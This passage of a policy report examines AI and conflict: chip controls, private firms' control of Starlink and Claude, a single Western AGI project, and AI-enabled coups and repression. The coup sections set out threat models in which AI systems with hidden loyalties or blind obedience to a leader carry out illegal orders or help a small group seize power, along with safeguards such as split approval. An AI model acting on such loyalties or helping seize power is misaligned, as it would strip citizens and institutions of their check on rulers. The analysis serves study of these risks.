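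The way governments introduce controls can also affect the risk of conflict. Bas and Coe warn that a state which expects to lose its foreign supplies may fight while it still has them. A country that expects to lose access to chips is more likely to stockpile them, smuggle them or build its own than to fight, but it has a similar incentive to act before the deadline. Introducing controls gradually would reduce that incentive. In Bas and Coe's model, keeping future changes secret would also reduce it, but secrecy would conflict with the openness that makes rivals less likely to misjudge each other.

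Chip controls do much less to restrain terrorists and criminals than to restrain rival states. A group that needs several dozen chips for a few weeks can rent them, so checks on cloud customers would probably stop more misuse than limits on the chips a country may buy. The current combination of restricted chips and open models therefore maintains the gap in computing power between rival states while giving small groups models that are only months old.

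Developers could also delay open releases rather than refuse them. While open models lag, defenders with early access to the best closed models can find flaws before most attackers have comparable tools. The delay protects only those who repair the flaws before it ends.

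## What changes when private companies hold the capability?

Governments control nuclear weapons, but companies build frontier AI, sell it abroad, and decide who may use it and for what. An army can therefore come to depend on a product whose maker objects to the army's plans. A government can also feel threatened by an AI product from a rival country, even if the rival's government did not commission it and does not control it.

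Private ownership could lead to conflict in at least three ways. A company might refuse or withdraw a service in a crisis, which could suddenly change the balance between two sides. A rival state might treat a company's progress as that of the company's government and react to a threat that doesn't exist. Or a government might seize or command a company and quickly gain a capability that its rivals had thought was privately held. No war is known to have started in any of these ways, and the best-documented wartime withdrawal of a service involved satellites, not AI.

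### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, for communications and drones. In September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav in the Kherson region, where Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian troops. Three people gave Reuters this account, according to Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* reports that he feared nuclear escalation. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon but learned little, according to the Reuters text in the Daily Asian Age (2025).

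Refusing to provide a service can matter as much as withdrawing it. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink that same month to cut coverage around Crimea. Isaacson later said that coverage there had never been on, and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it for an attack on the Russian fleet.

If Musk was right about the nuclear danger, his decisions made the war safer. But they gave Russia a reason to think nuclear threats could work on Ukraine's suppliers even when they did not work on its allies.

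In October 2026 it became much harder to tell who was in charge. Overnight on 13–14 October, Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began disconnecting terminals that moved too fast. Ukrainian troops had no warning and had to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Mediasat's *Starshield works again in Ukraine, but who restricted it is unclear* (2026) reports that terminals on drones cut out at 160 km/h, and sometimes at about 72 km/h. Officials announced a recovery within two days, but Ukraine regained full use only on 24 October, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink*.

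Nobody has accepted responsibility for the limits on Ukraine's Starshield access. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that any limits are up to the military and ultimately the president. Gulf News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026) collects the officials' answers. President Trump said he wasn't responsible and didn't think Musk was. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied the administration was involved. Vice President JD Vance said Musk understandably didn't want to get into the middle of a war unless the government was effectively directing him.

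Journalists' sources also disagree about who ordered the slowdown. Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, cite officials who traced the order to the White House, while CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes it to Musk. The slowdown came while Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop striking Russian oil refineries, which suggests a possible motive for the White House but doesn't prove that it gave the order.

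Congress couldn't find out who had authorised the restrictions either. On 20 November Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was still asking SpaceX. He warned that his committee could not fund government systems "that the government will not fully control", according to IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026).

#### Why an unreliable supplier could help start a war

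Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, so these cases show how a company can affect a war but not how it could start one. In the bargaining model, a war could start because the two sides disagree about what a company will do. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of winning if the defender keeps its satellite links and a 60% chance if it loses them. The defender trusts its supplier, so it puts the attacker's chance at 30%. The attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplier will cut the service, so it puts its own chance at 45%. They can't reach a peaceful deal if their combined losses from war would be less than 15% of what is at stake.

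Most wars cost more than that, so doubt about a supplier is more likely to aggravate a dispute than to cause a war by itself. But this doubt is hard to remove, because it concerns what the supplier will decide later. The two governments could tell each other everything about their own forces and still disagree about that.

A company that sells AI over the internet could suddenly cut off an army's access. An army can prevent this by running the model on its own computers, but the model may still refuse to do what the army wants.

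### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports the department's position that private vendors should not dictate how it uses technology it has acquired.

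Hegseth first proposed forcing Anthropic to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. A few days later, on 27 February 2026, he instead labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

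Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that its actions did not fit a real fear of sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Hegseth had wanted to compel the company to supply the technology he then called a risk, and officials were still discussing using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

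On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on a different law, which the majority held does not require bad intentions on the supplier's part. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused requests during an operation.

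The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

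The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its work for now, though the rest of the government may use it. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

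So far the government has excluded a company but has not forced one to supply AI on its terms. Still, the Defense Production Act proposal gives foreign planners good reason to doubt that a company's restrictions would survive a serious crisis. This doubt also weakens Patell and Guest's suggestion that American models could reassure other countries by refusing to help subjugate them. The Pentagon has now treated a model's refusals as a security risk, so it seems unlikely to buy one designed to refuse in wartime.

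### When a rival sees no difference

Some foreign analysts have not clearly separated American companies from the American state. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* quotes Xiao (2025) on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at Go. The researchers "consistently drew connections" between the company's abilities and American state power. DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company.

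This is evidence of how some military researchers wrote about one program, not of what Chinese leaders believe. But the view is natural in a country whose own policy is to move civilian technology into the armed forces. It could lead China to react to a product launch as if it were a weapons test.

Patell and Guest also point out that the researchers may be right. Even a fully independent company can sell strategic capabilities to its government, and the two may grow closer. American companies' work on cryptography in 2026 shows how quickly a private discovery can become a government concern.

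#### Mythos and the cryptography disclosure

In July 2026 Anthropic published two results from Mythos Preview, a model whose release it had restricted. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. The restricted release put Anthropic in an unusual position for a private company, with officials negotiating with it over a model with this kind of ability even as the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems.

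The next discovery did affect systems in use. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

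The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had been involved for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials since the summer that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* (HeadTopics) reports that the NSA wanted only small teams that coordinated closely with it to do such research. The companies appear to be continuing the work, and argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

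The United States told Britain's cybersecurity agency about the discovery through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Governments without such channels had to wait for the public warning on 2 December.

Nobody has reported that the NSA used the discovery to read anyone's messages, and VandeHei writes that the companies had not cracked encryption. But China can't rule out either possibility, and it knows that American officials had a head start of unknown length on a weakness that might expose Chinese communications. In this case, a Chinese analyst who assumed that the US government had the same abilities as the companies would have been roughly right.

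The disclosure was also somewhat reassuring. The newer encryption standards that fix the weakness are public, so China can switch to them too. The warning therefore reduced whatever advantage the United States had gained. A government that wanted to exploit the weakness for as long as possible would have preferred silence, though it might not have been able to count on that because two companies already knew about the problem.

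VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it. It may well make the models safer, but the secrecy makes it harder for foreign rivals to tell how far the government controls the companies, and they may assume that the control is complete.

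### One Western project or several?

The United States could go beyond closer ties with AI companies and merge Western AGI development into one project, as it did with the atomic bomb. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, 2024) compares a single project with several competing ones by their effects on racing, security against theft and the concentration of power.

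#### Racing

One argument for a single project is that competing companies have an incentive to rush and neglect safety, while a merged project would have no Western competitor. Hadshar and Davidson reply that teams inside it might still race each other, and that regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has benefits, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

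Pooling the West's chips might also widen the American lead over China, which would give the United States time to slow down when AI became dangerous. This depends on China not responding. Suppose the United States is 36 months from AGI and China is 42, a gap of six months. If pooling cuts the American time by a fifth while China carries on as before, the gap grows to about 13 months. But China needs to cut its own time by only about 17% to bring the gap back to six months. If China also cuts its time by a fifth, the gap shrinks to less than five months.

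A merger might not speed up American work, because it would add bureaucracy and perhaps reduce innovation. It could also provoke China to interfere, for example by blockading Taiwan. If politicians had justified the project as the way to beat China, it would be hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead. Supporters of MAIM would see the project as very similar to the bid for dominance that rivals are supposed to sabotage.

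If a merger left the government with the only project, it could make promises about that project more easily, an advantage Hadshar and Davidson don't discuss. At present, an American president who agreed with China to slow down would first have to bind several companies.

#### Security and power

Merging the companies' projects into one would leave fewer systems to protect and give the project better access to the government's security experts. It would also create a more attractive target, and attackers might start earlier, before its defences were ready. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require it of them. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to keep trying and would have more reason to steal from a merged project.

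Their main objection is that a single project would make it easier for a small group to seize control of the country. Without competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the rest of the world. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can supervise one project more closely than five. Rules could limit the project's authority and require it to share its models, but whoever ran it could later ignore them. Companies in a competitive market would find it harder to ignore the need to sell good products, because their survival depends on it.

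Hadshar and Davidson therefore lean against centralising, though they call its overall effect very unclear. They say they would be wrong if, for instance, only a single project could be made secure, or if China lacked the computing power to respond. Some developments since 2024 weaken their case. American companies have supplied most of the world's new AI computing power, so China might struggle to speed up, and AI companies still largely handle their own security. But two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses independently, which suggests that competitors can check each other's most alarming claims.

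#### Is a merger inevitable?

Some people argue that a single project will come about anyway, since training costs might rise until only one project can afford them, so it is better to design a good one early. Hadshar and Davidson answer that two projects can survive as long as total revenue is more than double the cost of each. In a $100 billion market, two companies that split the sales evenly could both make money if each project cost $40 billion, but not if each cost $60 billion.

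Another argument is that the leading company will automate its own research and leave everyone else behind. Governments could limit its lead by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much computing power as its best model. But this would spread powerful models more widely, making theft and misuse harder to prevent.

The government might also take control of the companies for national security reasons, but it can get what it needs from them through contracts. The NSA's reviews are some evidence for this, since they give the government influence over several companies without merging them. But the reviews are much less open than the oversight Hadshar and Davidson want.

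They think how well the projects are designed matters more than how many there are. One compromise would be a central project that only trains basic models and tests their safety, while private companies adapt the models and compete to sell them.

### A check on governments or an unaccountable power?

In each of the cases from Ukraine and the United States, a few people took decisions that affected many others.

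| Decision | Who made it | Who had little or no say |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting Starlink near Kherson, 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters' sources | Ukraine |
| Slowing Starshield, 2026 | Disputed: Musk or the White House | Ukraine and Congress |
| Limits on military use of Claude, 2026 | Anthropic | Congress and the public |
| Barring Claude from Pentagon work, 2026 | Trump and Hegseth, with courts reviewing it later | Anthropic, which had no chance to object beforehand |
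| Restricting Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic | Those without access |
| Timing the cryptography disclosure, 2026 | The companies and the US government | Most other governments and users of the encryption |

The hopeful view is that companies act as a check on governments. A government that wants to use AI for mass surveillance needs a willing supplier, and a refusal makes the plan public. On this view, a ruler who has to persuade several companies is less dangerous to citizens and neighbouring countries than one who owns the technology. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic told the appeals court the September ruling, if it stands, would let the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands.

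The opposing view is that nobody elected the companies, so voters can't remove Musk from SpaceX the way they can remove a president who misuses the army. An army also needs to know its equipment will work. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who is investigating the Pentagon's dependence on SpaceX, warned that "a single point of control" can be turned against the forces that rely on it, according to London Business News' *Who commands America's battlefield communications, the Pentagon, Trump or Musk?*.

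Each view seems right about a different kind of market. If the Pentagon can choose between four equally good suppliers, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing a particular use, all four will refuse only one time in 16. One company's objections will then rarely stop a determined government. If there is only one good supplier, that company can veto the use, whether on principle or on its owner's whim. Competition therefore makes companies less dangerous but also a weaker check on governments.

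How a company sets its limits also matters. Anthropic stated its limits during contract negotiations, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier. Ukrainian soldiers, by contrast, learned of the new speed limit only when their drones lost contact. Even the Anthropic dispute, which was more orderly, left a company and a government department arguing over whether the state may use AI for mass surveillance. Congress could settle that question by law, and could also require suppliers to give notice before they cut off an ally at war.

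## How does the distribution of AI inside a country affect coups, civil war and repression?

A ruler who wants to crush a protest and a general who wants to overthrow a ruler both need other people to do most of the work, and those people can refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. Thousands of police and soldiers were waiting, but local officials decided not to use force, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided confrontation, and legislators got inside and voted to end martial law within hours.

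If AI systems did the work of those soldiers and officials, the outcome would depend on whom the systems obeyed.

### Why coups fail and rulers fall

Coup plotters rarely control the whole army, but they can succeed with a small force if the rest of the armed forces stand aside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites coups that succeeded with 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and with ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Officers who expect a coup to succeed have little reason to risk their lives opposing it, so plotters try to look as if they have already won. This often doesn't work. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted more than 450 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half failed.

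Regime insiders overthrow dictators more often than popular uprisings do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

Rulers also need people who will staff ministries, run the economy and pay taxes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. Once AI can do the work, a government could neglect its citizens without anyone staging a coup. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable than those funded by taxes. A government that got most of its money from a few AI companies might become less accountable too.

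Soldiers can check a president's power by refusing orders. Replacing them with robots that obey only the president removes that check, but if the robots also need approval from several commanders, a court or a legislative committee, any of these can refuse instead. A company that supplies the AI can also refuse, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted Claude without its limits.

But the new check would involve far fewer people. An army contains thousands of soldiers who might disobey, and a plotter can't tell in advance which ones will. Five officials are much easier to bribe, threaten or replace.

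### How AI could help someone seize power

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and political strategy. They think the most likely coup plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

#### AI that obeys one leader

People can build an AI system that would support a coup without planning one. In one of the paper's scenarios, a government facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Later, the head of state gives an illegal order and some of the robots carry it out.

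Requiring AI to follow the law would help, but it wouldn't settle the hardest cases, such as a constitutional crisis in which the president and the courts disagree about what the law is. A human officer can ask colleagues, watch the news and wait, but an AI system may have only the information its commander gives it. A commander with a better AI adviser could also search for the legal argument most likely to get the system to comply.

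Loyal AI could also keep a new regime in power. Strikes and civil disobedience work because the economy needs the people who take part in them. After a coup, AI workers could replace the strikers and eventually the plotters' own allies.

#### AI that only a few people can use

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. The people in charge might keep the best systems to themselves, on the grounds that they were too dangerous to share. Davidson thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will make three years' worth of progress in the first four months after it takes over AI research. If that happened, having the newest model a few months before anyone else would be a very large advantage.

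A small group with an advantage in AI might hack into an automated army or secretly build its own weapons in automated factories. It might also use AI to help with an ordinary coup, such as by using military channels to spread false reports that the coup had already succeeded. Someone could also build AI systems with hidden loyalties, which is one reason Davidson and colleagues want independent experts to audit them.

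An elected leader could use AI to take power more gradually. Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent for every minor offence and leave supporters alone. Elections might still continue. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rose Hadshar imagines a future United States in which voters choose whoever offers them the most material benefits while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

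#### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguards. First, AI companies and governments would agree that AI systems should obey the law, that government AI should not serve one party, and that nobody should personally command enough military AI to stage a coup. Second, developers would enforce these rules with technical security measures that bind even their chief executives. Third, legislators from all major parties, auditors and many employees would know what the best systems could do, and several of these groups could use them, so that more people would have the information and tools to resist.

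A powerful leader could abolish the safeguards before seizing power. Davidson and colleagues accept this weakness, but reply that some safeguards would be hard for a leader to remove alone, such as a supplier's terms of service, which a president can't rewrite. They also think many leaders would seize power only if it were easy, so preventing easy opportunities helps. This seems right for opportunists but is less reassuring about a determined president, as the Pentagon has already excluded one supplier from its work over the supplier's terms.

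### Would rulers only change whom they depend on?

Some governments already want to replace officials with AI. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, reports that Russia's digital development minister thought AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents run half of federal government operations within two years.

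Seva Gunitsky argues that AI appeals to dictators because it could ease a trade-off they face. A talented general or minister is useful but could also lead a coup, so dictators often appoint loyal but less capable people and govern badly as a result. Dictators could use AI to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. But the bureaucrats it monitored were still able to resist, and under their pressure local governments began to abandon it in 2019.

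Gunitsky and his co-author Bruce Schneier argue that a ruler who automated his officials' work would come to depend on a few engineers instead. He couldn't judge the engineers' work, and they could delay a warning or adjust what he saw without anyone in the palace noticing. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them.

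Most autocracies can't build frontier AI, so the AI systems protecting their rulers would be foreign. The Emirates' AI plans rely on a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut them off for every customer until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler whose police and ministries relied on such models could lose access to the models in a day.

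This objection is strong as long as AI systems need people to maintain them. If AI could maintain and improve itself, as Davidson and colleagues expect, a dictator would no longer depend on engineers. Even before then, 50 engineers would have little reason to protect a crowd of protesters, though they could betray a dictator more easily than 50,000 soldiers could.

Citizens could also use AI against their rulers. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that people could have AI agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. This would make lying riskier for a politician who still needs votes, but it would do much less to stop one who controlled an automated army.

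### How likely is extreme concentration?

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If there were only an even chance of both, the overall chance of getting to this outcome in this way would be about 12%.

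Most of the 23% involves a head of government, who starts with an army and legal authority. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

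Policies to block the two main routes also conflict. A democratic government trying to stay ahead of an autocracy might work more closely with its best AI company, share secrets with it and protect it from competitors. These steps would make the second route easier.

The numbers have wide ranges, and nonplus describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Small differences in those inputs change the result a lot. If a route needs four things to happen and each has a 50% chance, the route has about a 6% chance. If each has a 60% chance, the route has about a 13% chance. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, since it comes with reasons that others can check. The total also leaves out most coups. A general who used AI to take over one small country would not count, nor would a regime in which several hundred people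 shared power.

### What AI has already done for repression

The best evidence of AI's effect on domestic politics concerns surveillance. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined data on 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

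It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later protest, because police buy cameras where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how many people protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually increased protest led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for differences such as local wealth, but the places that invested heavily may also have policed protests harder in other ways. The results are better evidence that the technology deterred protest than of how many protests it prevented.

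The companies also benefited, producing about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a facial recognition contract than before it, including products for commercial customers. Repression can therefore help build a country's AI industry, so an autocracy is less likely to have to choose between political control and technological progress.

Other countries can buy the same tools. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found 201 deals in which Chinese companies exported facial recognition and 128 in which American companies did. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest, but were not more likely to buy American AI.

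#### What rulers do with better information

Surveillance also changes how governments treat people who aren't protesting. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), by the political scientist Xu Xu, found that local governments in Chinese counties with more digital surveillance spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. A government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone else content. This is some evidence for the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, though the technology was much simpler than today's AI.

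Better information can also make violence more selective. In *Repression Technology* (2020), Anita Gohdes analysed more than 60,000 killings by the Syrian government during the civil war. A larger share of the killings targeted particular individuals where people had internet access, and the state could watch them through it, than where the government had cut access. Selective killing may draw less attention and drive fewer people to join rebels, so a fall in deaths doesn't always mean that repression has eased.

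#### Fewer protests and lasting stability

A government can prevent protests and still be fragile. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants for a population of around 16 million. Open opposition was rare until the regime collapsed. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic restrictions, even though the government had invested in facial recognition for years. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

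Regimes that use more digital repression seem to last longer. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright looked at 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year. Of these, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and those that survived had used significantly more digital repression on average. But rich, well-organised regimes can afford more surveillance and would probably last longer anyway.

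Facial recognition in the streets does little about the most common threat to dictators, which is removal by regime insiders. If the pattern Svolik found still holds, preventing every popular uprising would reduce a ruler's risk of being forced out by only about a tenth. AI that watched or replaced officers and ministers could matter much more, but there is hardly any evidence yet on how well that works.

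### What coup-proofing has done to armies

Rulers have long tried to protect themselves from coups by dividing their armed forces. They create presidential guards, militias and armed police who answer to different commanders, so that no single general can take the capital. Researchers call this counterbalancing, which is one form of coup-proofing.

Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) uses data on the security forces of 110 countries over 50 years. It finds that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterbalanced the army with other security forces. But creating a new force angered the regular army and could provoke a coup attempt. Counterbalancing also made a failed or half-successful coup more likely to grow into a civil war, because each side had its own troops.

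Sudan suffered most of these effects. President Omar al-Bashir built up the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces partly to protect himself from his own army. The commanders of both forces jointly removed him in 2019, and the two forces went to war in 2023.

Coup-proofing can also weaken an army against foreign enemies. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt studied wars between states from 1967 to 1999 and found that armies did worse in battle, measured by each side's losses, when they were more coup-proofed than their opponents. Caitlin Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), describes how Saddam Hussein restricted training and promoted officers for loyalty during much of Iraq's war with Iran. When he relaxed these measures for some units after 1986, those units fought far better.

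Some rulers keep rival ethnic groups out of the army instead, which can make a coup less likely but a rebellion by the excluded groups more likely.

#### Splitting control of military AI

Davidson and colleagues recommend that orders to military AI pass through several officials, or need the approval of several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. Under al-Bashir's counterbalancing, two forces had separate commanders, and each could fight without the other. Shared approval instead leaves one force that nobody can use alone, so there is no second army to start a civil war.

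The number of approvals matters. Suppose five officials share control:

| Rule | Officials a plotter needs | Officials needed to block a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can give orders | 1 | 5 |
| Two must approve | 2 | 4 |
| Three must approve | 3 | 3 |
| All five must approve | 5 | 1 |

If all five must approve, a coup is very difficult, but a single traitor or missile could leave the country undefended. Requiring three is a reasonable compromise, provided the five are independent. If the president appoints and can dismiss all of them, the president may need to replace only three.

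A committee may also be too slow to respond to an AI-run attack, so generals would have a good argument for letting one commander act alone. Governments could perhaps let commanders respond quickly to a foreign attack but require wider approval to deploy military AI in the country's own cities. That would work only if nobody could secretly change the software.

Davidson and colleagues also want armies to use AI from several developers, so that one compromised company can't control the whole force. This resembles counterbalancing. In a constitutional crisis, one company's systems might obey the president and another's might obey parliament, because they interpret the law differently. Two automated forces would then oppose each other, as rival human forces have in Sudan. Armies would avoid much of this danger if several developers built and tested the systems but all the systems had the same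 rules about whose orders to follow.

Most of this is conjecture. Counterbalancing works partly because soldiers don't want to shoot each other, so plotters hesitate to start a fight they might not win quickly. Nobody knows whether commanders would hesitate as much if the fight would destroy only machines.

### From unconstrained rulers to foreign wars

Concentrating AI within a country could also make war with other countries more likely. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks found that civilian dictatorships in which other senior figures could punish the leader started conflicts about as rarely as democracies did, while personal dictators and military rulers started more. If AI lets a leader do without the officers, officials and party colleagues who could punish a disastrous war, these civilian dictatorships may start more conflicts too.

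In the bargaining model, a small drop in how much of war's damage a ruler takes into account can be enough to cause war. In the earlier example of a sudden power shift, peace is barely possible when war would destroy four-fifths of the prize. If the declining state's ruler takes only nine-tenths of that damage into account, because machines do the fighting and the people who suffer can't remove him, the two states go to war.

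Some dictators have also kept their armies weak for fear of coups, which has restrained them from starting wars. A dictator with an automated army that was both loyal and competent would not have to choose between the two, as Saddam Hussein did, and might start wars that earlier dictators knew they would lose.

A government's promises not to attack would also become less believable. It can reassure a rival partly by giving its own legislature or courts the power to stop an attack, but if one person controls the country's military AI, those institutions can't provide that reassurance. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, doubt that the winner of an AI race would necessarily remain stable internally, so its rivals would also have to worry about who might seize its AI later. Davidson and colleagues think a coup in the leading AI country could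 eventually give the plotters control over the rest of the world.

Other countries therefore have an interest in how the United States and China divide control of AI at home, but little influence over it. They can, however, hold some of the hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Someone who seized power in one of those countries would then control only part of what they needed to dominate the others.

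## Do inclusive and legitimate institutions reduce conflict?

If AI could let a few people rule without anyone else's consent, an obvious remedy is to put AI under institutions that give many people a say, or that most people at least accept. Whether such institutions also make war and political violence less likely is a separate question. Political scientists have studied it for decades in governments and international organisations, but not in bodies that control AI.

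### How they might prevent violence

A group with a share in decisions has less to gain from fighting, because it already gets some of what it wants. Inclusion can also ease a commitment problem, because the losers of an election will accept defeat more readily if a court or a veto stops the winners from jailing them. Rivals learn from open debate what a government would fight over. When many people have to agree, decisions take longer, which leaves time to correct mistakes. In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill every adult man in the rebel city of Mytilene. It reversed the decision the next day, and a ship carrying the new order arrived just in time to stop the massacre.

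Legitimate institutions may reduce conflict because people comply with their decisions without being forced, even when they dislike them. Rivals who accept a court's authority can also let it settle a dispute they might otherwise fight over.

Researchers measure inclusion by asking experts which groups hold real power, by checking constitutions for rules such as reserved seats, or by using a democracy index. These measures can give different results, since a constitution may reserve posts that nobody fills. To measure sociological legitimacy, researchers survey people about whether they trust an institution or feel obliged to obey it. Surveys can't measure normative legitimacy, because deciding whether an institution has the right to rule requires moral argument.

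### Excluded groups and rebellion

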